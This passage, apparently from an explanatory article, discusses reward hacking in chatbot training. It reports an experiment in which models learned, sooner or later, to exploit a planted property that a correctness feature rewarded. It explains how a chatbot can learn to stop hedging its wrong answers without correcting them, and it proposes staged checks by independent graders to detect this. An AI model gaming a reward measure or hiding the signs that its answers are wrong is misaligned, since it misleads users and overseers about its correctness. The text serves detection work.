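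How soon the model exploited the property seems to depend on whether the property accompanied good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, where 1 means the property is equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers. Exploitation began after 460 steps or more in the two runs with the lowest ratios (0.53 and 0.57), but at steps 68 and 116 in the two with the highest (1.02 and 1.09). Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is worrying for a feature meant to measure correctness. A confident tone that usually accompanies correct answers is hard to detect in validation data and may also be among the first things a chatbot learns to exploit.

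The experiment makes the problem look simpler than it usually is. The planted bonus was large and easy to earn, and the rubric judge was a language model that may have had its own biases. In ordinary training, nobody has a separate score with the bias removed.

Training can also damage a measure by removing the signs it relies on. Suppose a correctness feature detects wrong answers partly by their hedging. If training teaches the chatbot to stop hedging its wrong answers without correcting them, the feature will separate right answers from wrong ones less well. In the linear model, this is a fall in the feature's loading on correctness.

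A developer can test for both kinds of change by treating stages of training as groups. At several points in a run, independent checkers grade a fresh sample of the chatbot's answers, and the developer plots the feature's score against their grades. If answers with the same grade score higher late in training than at the start, the chatbot has found another way to raise the score. If the line has become flatter, the feature now responds less to correctness. The sample should include ordinary answers as well as the highest-scoring ones, because choosing only high-scoring answers would by itself make the feature look worse. The checkers' grades also have to stay out of the reward, or the chatbot may learn to exploit the checkers too.
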